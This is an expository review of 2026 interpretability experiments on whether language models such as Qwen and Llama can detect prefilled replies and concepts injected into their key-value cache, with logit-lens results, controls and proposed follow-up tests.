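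Lindsey's explanation is that the model compares the reply with a cached prediction of what it was going to say. An attention head could do this if its query represented the word in the reply and its key represented the predicted word. But the added vector may instead make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that the reply fits the context and the model needs no record of a prediction. Or the model may make the comparison earlier, when it processes the word "bread", and save the result in that word's cache entry.

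In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested the timing by changing the cache only after the reply was complete. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and in some runs they started the reply with "Haggis is". The model then had to say whether someone had prefilled its reply. For five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

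They then replaced the keys and values of the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. This kind of replacement could also produce false alarms. When the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in the entries for a request about a different topic made it report a prefill in all eight subjects tested, for at least one timing of the swap.

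The entries for the reply stayed the same, so the model's verdict must have depended on the entries for the user's message. But the new entries came from a different request and hold the word "haggis" as well as any plan to write about it, so the model may only have checked whether the reply matched the request. This explains the original verdicts less well, because haggis is a reasonable answer to a request for any food. Still, a model could judge from the words alone that haggis is an unusual choice.

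Models can also detect many prefills from their style. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were much more likely to detect a prefilled line of reasoning after a different model had rephrased it. Warning models about possible prefills increased both correct detections and false alarms.

### A concept present only in the cache

Lindsey also told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they noticed any. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. But the injected vector was still active while the model answered, so it did not need to read an earlier state.

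Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed the vector before asking. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers:

1. They added a vector for a concept, such as "death", to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first user message and a fixed reply.
2. They removed the vector but kept the cache.
3. They added a second user message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and began the answer with "The answer is".
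4. They recorded the probability that the next word was "yes".

The text was identical with and without the injection, and the model wrote none of it while the vector was active. Any difference in the answer therefore had to come through the cached keys and values.

With only this question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the first message. The document explains how information passes through the cache, states that models can introspect, and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

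The injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80 with the document, compared with about 1.5 without it. The document therefore did more than raise the starting probability of "yes". If that had been its only effect, the injection would have raised the probability from 0.8% to about 1.2%.

But the model did not seem to recognize what the researchers had done to it. Accuracy here is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50%. With the explanatory document, accuracy was 70% when the prompt correctly described an injection and 84% when it falsely described a change to the model's weights. With a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. The model could answer that question correctly just because the concept was still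 active in the cache, without detecting that anyone had put it there.

### Which concept was it?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They shuffled the list between trials, so a general tendency to produce words about death, for example, would not lead to the right number.

They measured the result as mutual information, which is how much knowing the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. If *x* is the injected concept and *y* the chosen one,

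$$I = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The maximum for nine equally likely concepts is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely concepts. That prompt was poetically worded and used with a document about human introspection, and under those conditions the model did no better than chance at detecting whether there had been an injection. The prompt that produced the 39.9% figure gave 1.05 bits with the document and 0.61 bits without it.

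Even 1.05 bits may overstate the model's success. Under that prompt, the model gave the right answer a probability of 99.7% for "programming" and 95.6% for "truth", but only 38.9% for "love" and less than 12% for each of the other six concepts. It also favored "programming" and "truth" when the researchers had injected a different concept. Averaged over all nine concepts, the right answer had a probability of about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

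### Why the signal weakens before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a logit lens to read these identification results from layer 62, not from the model's final output. They used the same method to follow the probability of "yes" across the model's layers.

The injection affected layers 21 to 42, but the signal in the answer did not appear until about layer 48. The gap between runs with and without an injection was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The signal then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept was injected peaked at layers 61 and 62 and also dropped before the output.

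A model's denial can therefore hide information that its middle layers contain. But a logit lens reads an unfinished computation. If the probability of "yes" is high at layer 60 and low in the output, the last layers might be suppressing a correct answer, or they might be correcting an early guess.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) provides some evidence that the signal is specific, from a control experiment on two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the models denied an injection, the injection often multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" in middle layers by 10 to 1,000. With ordinary questions whose answer was "no", injecting a concept generally did not have this effect and tended to favor "no".

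The late drop may come from training that teaches models to deny having unusual abilities. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found features in Gemma 3 27B that tend to be active just before or within negative answers. Other features, which respond to an injection, suppress these features. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, removing directions associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They did not test whether the same mechanism causes the drop in Qwen.

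### Could it be a general disturbance?

An injection might disturb the model in a way that makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked this with several kinds of unrelated question. For questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the Earth is a planet, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence against a general bias toward "yes", because a probability near 0% or 100% changes little even when the odds change a lot. Multiplying the odds by 80, for example, would raise a probability of 0.001% only to 0.08%.

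Questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. The same push would raise a probability from 50% to almost 99%, but the answers to these questions moved by at most 8.0 points. The results are least reassuring for four questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Their answers moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they moved more than the answer about injection. With the explanatory document, the answer about injection moved more than theirs, by 39.1 points.

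Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. So the effect requires more than a large change to the cache. But this control does not show that the model recognizes the concept, because a random direction may disturb later processing less than a meaningful one does.

The explanatory document had very different effects in other models. The table shows accuracy for the prompt that correctly describes the injection:

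| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 50.1% | 55% | 75.2% |
| Explanatory document | 69.6% | 88.6% | 37.9% |

In Llama, the document raised the probability of "yes" to 97% without an injection. An accuracy of 37.9% then implies a probability of about 73% with an injection, so injecting a concept made the model less likely to report one. A document that argues for introspection can thus make a model report an injection whether or not one occurred.

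### Noticing an anomaly without its content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They injected 821 concepts while the models answered and examined the wrong guesses. Qwen named 4,733 wrong concepts, and 74.8% of them were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was.

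They also stopped the injection at the end of the user's message, so its effects could reach the answer only through the cache. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in middle or late layers. This suggests that in the usual experiment, the model often names the concept correctly because the injection continues after it has said "yes" and pushes it to talk about the concept.

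Detection was sometimes doubtful. In many layers, an injected model was about as likely to say "yes" when asked whether a different model in a transcript had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the detection is real. But they withdrew an earlier claim that models have "direct access" to the injection, after finding that a longer prompt greatly reduced detection even when the question was about the model itself.

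Choosing from a list requires some information about content, so an anomaly signal alone cannot explain the results with nine concepts. But the concept could remain in the cache and make the model more likely to choose the matching item, without the model detecting that the concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this possibility. They claim only that the model's answers carry information about whether a concept was injected and which one.

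### How to tell a past state from a disturbance

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain, and it must come from a representation of those states, not just from their effects. Injecting a concept only into the cache meets the first condition. The second is harder to test. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. Such a program could be very accurate without representing its own state in this sense.

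One experiment tested whether models can at least distinguish an injection from text with a similar effect. Some trials injected a vector for a concept. Others injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could report only an injection or nothing unusual, they often reported the text as an injection. When they could also report manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

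This result is consistent with a general anomaly signal, but it does not rule out access to earlier states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that text also changes a model's internal vectors, so a model might read its state correctly and still be wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues injected the concept at the question itself, so their experiment did not test memory of an earlier turn.

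In a more direct test, researchers would inject a concept into one of two earlier turns and ask the model which one. The model could not identify the turn just by detecting a disturbance somewhere in the conversation. Researchers could then block attention to the altered cache entries, or restore their original values, just before the question. If the model still answered correctly, it would have to be using information about the injection that was already stored in later entries.

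The list of concepts needs a control too. Researchers could show the model the same shuffled list after the same injection and ask it to pick any item, without mentioning injections. If the model chose the injected concept just as often, the original result would show that the concept persists in the cache, not that the model can report where the concept came from.
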